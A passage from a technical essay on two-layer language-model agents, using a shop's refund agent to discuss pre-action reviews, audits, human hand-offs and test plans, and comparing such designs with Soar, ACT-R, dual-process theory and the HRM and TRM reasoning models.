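A safe run is therefore evidence only about cases that meet the same conditions. The shop can write those conditions into code that checks the policy version, product, type of damage and price every time the script runs, and sends any case that doesn't match to the executive.

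### Reviewing important actions before they happen

A review just before an action has an advantage over any test of the procedure because it examines the actual case. A fresh call to a language model can compare the proposed action with the shop's written rules without seeing the reasoning behind it, so it is less likely to repeat the same mistake. The agent can review large payments thoroughly and trivial ones briefly or not at all. It can also review changes to its own goals and stored procedures, which may affect thousands of later actions. Developers have commercial reasons to build such reviews even if they care little about safety, because the reviews also prevent wasted money and embarrassing replies.

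*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) models a review of this kind on human self-control, in which the prefrontal cortex keeps rules in mind and suppresses impulses that would break them. Before each important action, the agent states what it intends to do, retrieves the relevant rules, and reasons about whether they allow it. It then goes ahead, changes the action, or refers the decision to a person. There are four levels of rules, covering all agents, one workflow, one agent, and temporary situations such as a supply disruption.

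Bandara and colleagues tested the review on agents that ordered stock for supermarkets, using ten wordings of each of four situations. The agents made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs, and the review added an average of 0.65 seconds. In one of the two errors, the agent retrieved the rule requiring human approval for orders above $10,000 but still made the wrong decision on a $45,000 order. A line of code comparing the two amounts would have been right in all ten runs of that situation.

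Bandara and colleagues conclude that reasoning about rules produces more consistent behaviour than enforcing them from outside, but their experiment did not include outside enforcement for comparison. They also recommend adding fixed checks where an application needs certainty.

The main difficulty in a two-layer agent is that this review takes place inside calls to a language model. The refund script makes no such calls, so the agent would never review the actions it performs most often. Each new stored procedure would leave more actions unreviewed. Reviewing every scripted refund would solve this, but it would add more than half a second to a script that finishes in under a second.

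The first response is to put checks in code, such as the comparison of policy versions described earlier. These checks apply no matter which layer initiates the payment, but they cover only conditions that someone anticipated and wrote down.

Spot audits can find faults that nobody anticipated. Suppose the script handles 1,000 cases a month and the executive reviews 50 of them at random, at 4p each, or £2 in total. If the script is wrong 3.5% of the time, the shop has an 83% chance of seeing at least one mistake. If it is wrong only 0.2% of the time, the chance falls to 10%. The audit also fails if the executive is still working from the old policy.

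The shop needs a forced hand-off for rare and serious cases. Besides the high-stakes triggers described earlier, code can hand over the first 50 cases after a policy change. The hand-off still depends on recognising the case. A customer who writes "the steam got my hand" has reported an injury without using the word "injury", so the trigger needs its own tests with unusual wording.

### A test plan

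The shop should test the whole agent on past cases before it goes live, and again after each change of policy or model. It should first compare the two-layer agent with a single good model that has a cached prompt, the lowest reasoning effort that works, and the same cases, tools and number of attempts. Otherwise the shop may credit the second layer with savings that came from caching or lower effort.

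Next, the shop can remove or disable one part at a time.

| Version of the agent | What it means if the results barely change |
|---|---|
| The executive handles everything | The fast layer saves little |
| The fast layer works alone, and cases it cannot handle count as failures | The executive adds little |
| Hand-offs happen at random, at the usual rate | The trigger does not pick out the difficult cases |
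| Each hand-off clears working memory | The second layer does not use what the first one recorded |

These tests should report both scores as well as their difference, since equal scores may mean that both versions fail. Testing different cases is also more informative than repeating one case. Wang and colleagues estimate that three runs of one task would misclassify 16.1% of skills, while one run of each of three tasks would misclassify 11.4%.

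The shop should then change one condition at a time. It can switch to the free-lid policy, rename a database field, mark the lids as out of stock, or add an injury to an ordinary complaint. The policy change is the devaluation test described earlier.

Average times can hide long waits. If 95% of cases take one second and the other 5% take a minute, the average is just under four seconds. The shop should report the slowest 5% and 1% of cases separately, because those are often the hand-offs and failed procedures.

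Finally, the comparison has to include the cost of errors. Suppose the two-layer agent costs 0.5p per request and makes a £35 mistake in 1% of cases, while the single model costs 1p and makes the same mistake in 0.8%. Including mistakes, the two-layer agent costs 35.5p per request and the single model 29p. Reliably detecting that difference in error rates would take about 35,000 requests for each agent if they handled different requests. A shop with a few thousand past cases cannot determine which agent is better by counting errors, but it can test every kind of case in which a single mistake would be expensive.

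## How closely the designs match Soar, ACT-R and the mind

Designers of two-layer agents borrow terms such as "working memory", "habit" and "System 1" from theories of the mind, but a shared term is weak evidence that the mechanisms are the same. A better comparison covers what each system stores, what triggers a transfer of control, what happens after the transfer and what the system learns. For example, the refund agent's hand-off looks like an impasse in Soar because both bring in slow reasoning when fast knowledge is not enough, although the details differ.

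| Question | Soar's impasse | The refund agent's hand-off |
|---|---|---|
| What does it store? | A network of symbols that every rule can read | A typed record of the case, plus the executive's prompt |
| What triggers the change? | No rule settles the next choice | Confidence falls below a threshold, or a check fails |
| What happens next? | Soar reasons in a separate substate and returns a result | The executive takes over the case and may pay or reply itself |
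| What does it learn? | A rule built from the facts that the reasoning used | Nothing, unless a separate compiler later processes the run |

The designs resemble Soar in purpose. The third row matters most to the shop because Soar can try out a bad idea in the substate without changing the original state, whereas an executive may already have made a payment by the time it finds that its idea is bad.

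### The July 2026 review of mechanisms

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* applies a fuller version of this method to ten older architectures, eight general programs for running agents (such as LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK) and 42 recent systems that specialise in particular mechanisms. For each mechanism, the reviewers recorded its state, what has control, the trigger, what persists, what counts as failure, what the system learns and how it limits resource use. They accepted a match only if both the stored state and the control step corresponded. For instance, a program that saves checkpoints does not count as having Soar's impasses, because saving a checkpoint does not open a separate workspace for a particular kind of failure.

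The reviewers then gave each match two codes, one for its relation to the older architecture and one for its depth.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E1 | The newer work names the older architecture as a source of the mechanism |
| E2 | The newer system has a corresponding structure |
| E3 | It solves the same problem with a different internal organisation |
| E4 | The structures look alike, but nothing suggests that one came from the other |
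| D0 | The two share only an idea or a label |
| D1 | The newer system offers a similar operation, such as a command to search memory |
| D2 | It has explicit stored state and components |
| D3 | A trigger carries out the control step automatically |
| D4 | Experience changes how the system makes that control decision in future |

The E codes label kinds of relation, not grades. An agent whose designers cite ACT-R but give it only a memory-search command would get E1 and D1. An agent that learns from results what to remember, in its own way, would get E3 and D4.

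For nine of the ten architectures, at least one recent system reached D3 or D4. The exception was Hearsay-II, at D2. Programs such as AutoGen pass messages between agents, but they have no scheduler that picks the next contribution by its value to a partial solution.

Most of the matches are partial, however. Several systems each reproduce part of Soar's response to an impasse. PALADIN classifies tool errors and chooses a recovery for each kind, Shepherd can return to an earlier point in a run and try another branch, and Reflexion uses feedback from a failed attempt in later ones. No reviewed system links these steps and then saves a rule restricted to the conditions that mattered. Several systems learn what to store and retrieve, but none ties a memory's activation to its retrieval time and to the value of acting on it, as ACT-R does.

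Documented inheritance was also rare. In the reviewers' main list, only descendants of BDI (belief–desire–intention) received E1 codes. In BDI, an agent keeps a chosen goal until a stated condition for dropping it is met. Many of the other systems seem to have reached similar solutions independently.

### Five missing combinations

The reviewers identified five combinations of mechanisms that no system in their collection had. The refund examples below are invented.

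| Missing combination | Older source | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, retrieval time, usefulness and upkeep cost in one rule for memory | ACT-R | An old claim enters the prompt only if it is likely to improve the decision enough to justify fetching it |
| A classified impasse, a protected workspace and compilation of the result | Soar | The executive works out a bundle refund on a copy of the case, returns only the amount, and saves a rule with its conditions |
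| Competition for a small workspace, broadcast of the winner and learning what to admit | LIDA | Photo evidence wins a place more often after it has changed decisions |
| A lasting goal, conditions for reconsidering it and authority to change the method | BDI, and MIDCA, which diagnoses its own reasoning failures | The goal of settling the claim stays fixed while the agent switches from a failing script to the executive |
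| One estimate of uncertainty that controls spending, interruption and stopping | Sigma, which reasons with probabilities, and EPIC, which models processing delays | Doubt about a photograph survives the hand-off and triggers another check before payment |

The reviewers dropped a sixth candidate when they found GraSP, which already had the whole combination. GraSP uses past success to adjust its confidence in each skill, checks every step and tries a limited set of repairs. If those fail, it makes a new plan or returns to step-by-step reasoning.

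Nobody knows whether the five combinations would improve an agent, because the reviewers proposed experiments but ran none. The codes are also provisional because a single coder assigned them, and different codes could produce a different list of gaps. The reviewers did not keep counts of their search results, so they cannot say how much they missed. Each code describes the deepest match they found, which may be far from typical.

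They recommend making goals, uncertainty, budgets and recovery states explicit before automating compilation, and this advice holds even if some codes are wrong. Without this step, an agent may learn shortcuts whose conditions nobody can inspect. For the shop, this means building the typed record before the compiler.

### Direct combinations with ACT-R and Soar

Some designers start from the older architectures. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) draws on Soar and similar systems for CoALA, a framework that describes an agent by its memories, actions and decision cycle.

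In CoALA's terms, the refund agent's working memory holds the current case. Its long-term memory contains episodes (past refunds), facts (the refund policy) and procedures (the language model's weights and the agent's code). Some actions, such as paying a customer, affect the outside world. The internal actions are retrieving from long-term memory, reasoning over working memory, and learning, which means writing to long-term memory. In each cycle the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out, much as Soar does with operators. Sumers and colleagues warn that saving a new procedure is riskier than saving a fact or an episode, because it can introduce bugs or let the agent act against its designers' intentions.

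CoALA makes it easier to compare agents, but an agent can fit the framework without having anything like an impasse or chunking. The framework also puts the executive's model and the refund script in the same procedural memory, so it does not distinguish the slow layer from the fast one.

LLM-ACTR goes further and uses ACT-R itself. In *Cognitive LLMs*, Wu, Oltramari and colleagues (2024) converted the decision process of an ACT-R model of a manufacturing task into numerical form and used it to train extra layers in a language model. The trained model did better on the task than language models that relied on written reasoning alone, though part of that gain may have come simply from training on the task. The language model learned from what ACT-R produced but did not acquire its buffers, activation equations or compilation.

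*Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model* (Zhu and Simmons, 2024) kept more of the older design. A language model supplied knowledge to a cognitive architecture, which controlled an agent in a simulated kitchen. The architecture checked and updated that knowledge as the agent worked. This was more efficient than running the agent entirely on a language model. CogRec, the recommender described earlier, combines a language model with Soar in a similar way. The two 2024 studies predate compilers such as SkillCache, so they do not show whether a cognitive architecture would save more than a compiler.

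### The designs side by side

The table compares typical designs, and individual agents and robots vary.

| | Number of modules | Working memory | Trigger for deliberation | Form of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soar | One decision procedure for fast and slow behaviour, with separate long-term memories | A network of symbols with no fixed size limit | An impasse | Chunking saves a rule that Soar can use at once |
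| ACT-R | One rule system connected to modules for vision, movement, facts and goals | A fixed set of buffers, each holding one fact | No special trigger; deliberation is a longer chain of rules and retrievals | Compilation merges two rules, and the new rule gains trust slowly |
| Dual-process theory | Two types of process, with no fixed number of systems | Limited, and necessary only for Type 2 | Doubt about the default answer, or something surprising | Practice makes some deliberate skills automatic |
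| Language-model agents | From one model in a loop to several models and scripts | The prompt, sometimes with an outside record | Low confidence, a missing procedure, a failed check or high stakes | A separate program or model saves scripts and skills |
| Layered robots | Often two or three layers, sometimes within one network | The latest signal from the slow layer, plus any task record | Often none, because the slow layer runs at fixed intervals | Training before use, usually with no compilation on the job |

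The refund agent is most like dual-process theory in how it divides work between a default response and a slower process that may step in. It is more like Soar when a missing procedure triggers the hand-off. Robots such as Helix resemble neither in this respect.

Soar and ACT-R also learn procedures as a by-product of acting. Most language-model agents need a separate compiler, so their designers have to decide when to run it and what it may save. Dual-process theory is of little help with these decisions because it does not specify how practice can make a skill automatic.

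### Objections to dual-process theory

Psychologists disagree about whether human thinking divides into two types. *An Evaluation of Dual-Process Theories of Reasoning* (Osman, 2004) argued that a single system could produce the results that others attribute to two. On this account, mental representations differ by degree in strength, stability and distinctness. Weak ones can influence people without their awareness, stronger ones allow conscious control, and very strong ones act automatically. Practice would then strengthen a representation without moving it to another system.

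Keren and Schul (2009) argued in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* that two-system theories were too vague and rested on weak evidence. Such theories list pairs of opposites, such as fast and slow or unconscious and conscious. Many of these are matters of degree, and they need not go together. Six independent yes-or-no features would allow 64 combinations, so a two-system theory has to explain why only two are common. Keren and Schul also wanted evidence that each system could operate without the other.

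In *The Mythical Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argued that researchers had assumed, without properly testing it, that consciousness, intention, efficiency and control are correlated features of mental processes. A practised driver, for example, steers intentionally and can stop at will, yet steering takes little attention.

Evans and Stanovich had answered the earlier critics in 2013. They accepted that many of the listed features do not reliably occur together, but their definition needs only two, autonomy and the use of working memory. They also distinguished types of processing from styles of thinking, and argued that Type 2 thinking can vary continuously in how careful it is without ruling out two types. They replied to the single-system view that calling all thinking "rule-based" does not show that one mechanism does all of it. They cited the time-pressure and memory-load experiments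 described earlier, brain imaging, and differences between people of higher and lower cognitive ability.

Their 2018 paper with Pennycook and others, *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*, gave Melnikoff and Bargh much the same answer, that the theory does not require all the features to occur together. This answers the objection but makes the theory less useful to designers. If autonomy doesn't guarantee speed or error, designers can infer little about how fast or reliable a process will be from the label Type 1.

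### Which design choices depend on the dispute

The dispute matters most to designers who want an agent to behave like a person. A simulated character such as GEMS needs a realistic account of when habit overrides deliberation. If Osman is right, designers might do better to model habit and deliberation as points on one scale than as separate controllers. Researchers who use a two-layer agent to predict human mistakes also need its layers to correspond to something in people.

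The case for the refund agent does not depend on how closely it matches Soar, ACT-R or the mind. A script is useful if it handles enough cases cheaply and correctly, and the reason for a hand-off threshold is that mistakes and consulting the executive both have costs. A robot needs a fast balance controller because it can fall before a large model responds. Roitman calls small decision models "System 1", but the reasons to use them are their speed, cost and calibration, whatever they are called.

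The borrowed label can still lead designers to assume wrongly that several features come together. A team might expect its fast layer to be error-prone because human intuition can be, and so send date checks to the executive, although ordinary code does them better. It might also trust an answer because slow reasoning produced it, although the executive can reason at length from an outdated policy. Speed, accuracy and openness to inspection need separate tests in each layer.

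### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A design can also borrow from the brain's anatomy and timing. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced HRM, a small puzzle-solving network with 27 million parameters. The network contains a slow module for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed computation, based on evidence that higher areas of the brain work over longer timescales than lower ones. Unlike the refund agent, HRM has no stored procedures or tools.

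Each module keeps a state, which is an array of numbers. At step $i$, the fast state $z_L$ and the slow state $z_H$ change as follows:

$$z_L^{i} = f_L(z_L^{i-1}, z_H^{i-1}, x)$$

$$z_H^{i} = f_H(z_H^{i-1}, z_L^{i}) \quad \text{every } T \text{ steps}$$

Here $x$ is the puzzle, and $f_L$ and $f_H$ are the two modules. The slow state stays the same between its updates. Wang and colleagues intended the fast module to settle on a partial result, which the slow module would use to set a new direction. In their experiments $T$ was 2, and one pass through the network had two such cycles, or four fast updates and two slow ones. An outer loop then fed the states back in for up to 16 passes. During training, the network also learned when to stop, which Wang and colleagues compared to switching between System 1 and System 2.

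HRM trained on only about 1,000 original examples per benchmark, plus rotated, recoloured and otherwise altered copies for some benchmarks. It solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus, 74.5% of large mazes and 40.3% of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. An ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same examples, solved none of the Sudokus or mazes and 21% of the ARC puzzles.

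Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse brain, using a measure of how many independent directions a system's activity varies in:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation in one direction, so activity spread evenly over ten directions scores 10. After training, the slow module scored 90 and the fast one 30, a ratio of about 3. In the mouse cortex, the ratio between higher and lower areas is about 2.25. Both modules of an untrained HRM scored about 41, so the difference came from training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. A similar ratio does not show that HRM and the cortex store, pass on or learn the same things, or that the difference between the modules helps HRM solve puzzles.

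### What the slow module contributed

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes tests by the organisation behind the benchmark. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which is impressive for its size, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. (By early 2026, the best scores in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) were 94.5% and 72.9%, from a combination of much larger models.)

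ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with a transformer, the standard type of network behind language models, and kept the rest of the system. With the same number of parameters and no special tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. The two performed equally well with only one pass through the outer loop. HRM also used more computation, so the five-point gap may not come from its hierarchy.

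The outer loop made a much larger difference. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

Much of the score also came from learning the particular tasks in the test. HRM trains on each task's example pairs, though not on the answers it has to predict. It cannot attempt a task whose identifier was absent from training. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the example pairs from the test tasks, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% when the other training tasks were included.

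Most later studies found that having two modules is unnecessary. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module and expanded the fast one from four layers to eight. This version did about as well or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presents TRM, a model that is smaller than HRM and trained differently. Versions of TRM vary the number of networks separately from the number of states they keep.

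| Model | Hard Sudokus solved (%) |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0 |
| TRM, one network and two states | 87.4 |
| TRM, two networks and two states | 82.4 |
| TRM, one network and seven states | 77.6 |
| TRM, one network and one state | 71.9 |

TRM performed better with one network than with two, but it still did better with two states than with one. Jolicoeur-Martineau explains the advantage of two states without referring to the brain: one state holds the current draft answer and the other holds the reasoning behind it, and a network with only one state has to mix them. TRM still updates its reasoning six times for each update of the answer. The results are therefore evidence against separate planner and worker networks, but they do not rule out a benefit from updating two kinds of information at different rates.

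The planner and worker labels also fit some tasks poorly. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, changed HRM's internal states while it worked. On Sudoku, freezing the slow state early cut the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, while freezing the fast state had almost no effect. On mazes, the fast state held the unfinished route. From the fourth step onward, replacing it with the fast state from another maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points, while the same swap of the slow state mattered little until the final step. A single-state network that repeatedly refined its answer solved slightly more whole Sudokus than HRM.

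A trained network can nevertheless depend heavily on its slow module. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) reports that freezing the slow module of two-speed language models after training nearly doubled the prediction error of the version with the most steps. This shows that the fast module had learned to rely on the slow one, but not that a network trained without a slow module would have done worse. Ge and colleagues tested whether it would.

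Later work applied the idea to language instead of puzzles. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, keep separate slow and fast layers and again cite the brain. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, ran a more closely matched test with 730-million-parameter language models. They compared a model with one state to a model with a slow and a fast state, keeping the training data, parameters and number of updates the same. The two-state model gained more than a point on three of ten benchmarks and lost more than a point on three others, including a fall from 29.2% to 22.0% on a set of mathematics problems. They did not repeat the training with different random starting points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Both states also shared one module, unlike those in HRM-Text. Huang and colleagues were still testing a version with separate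 modules when they published.
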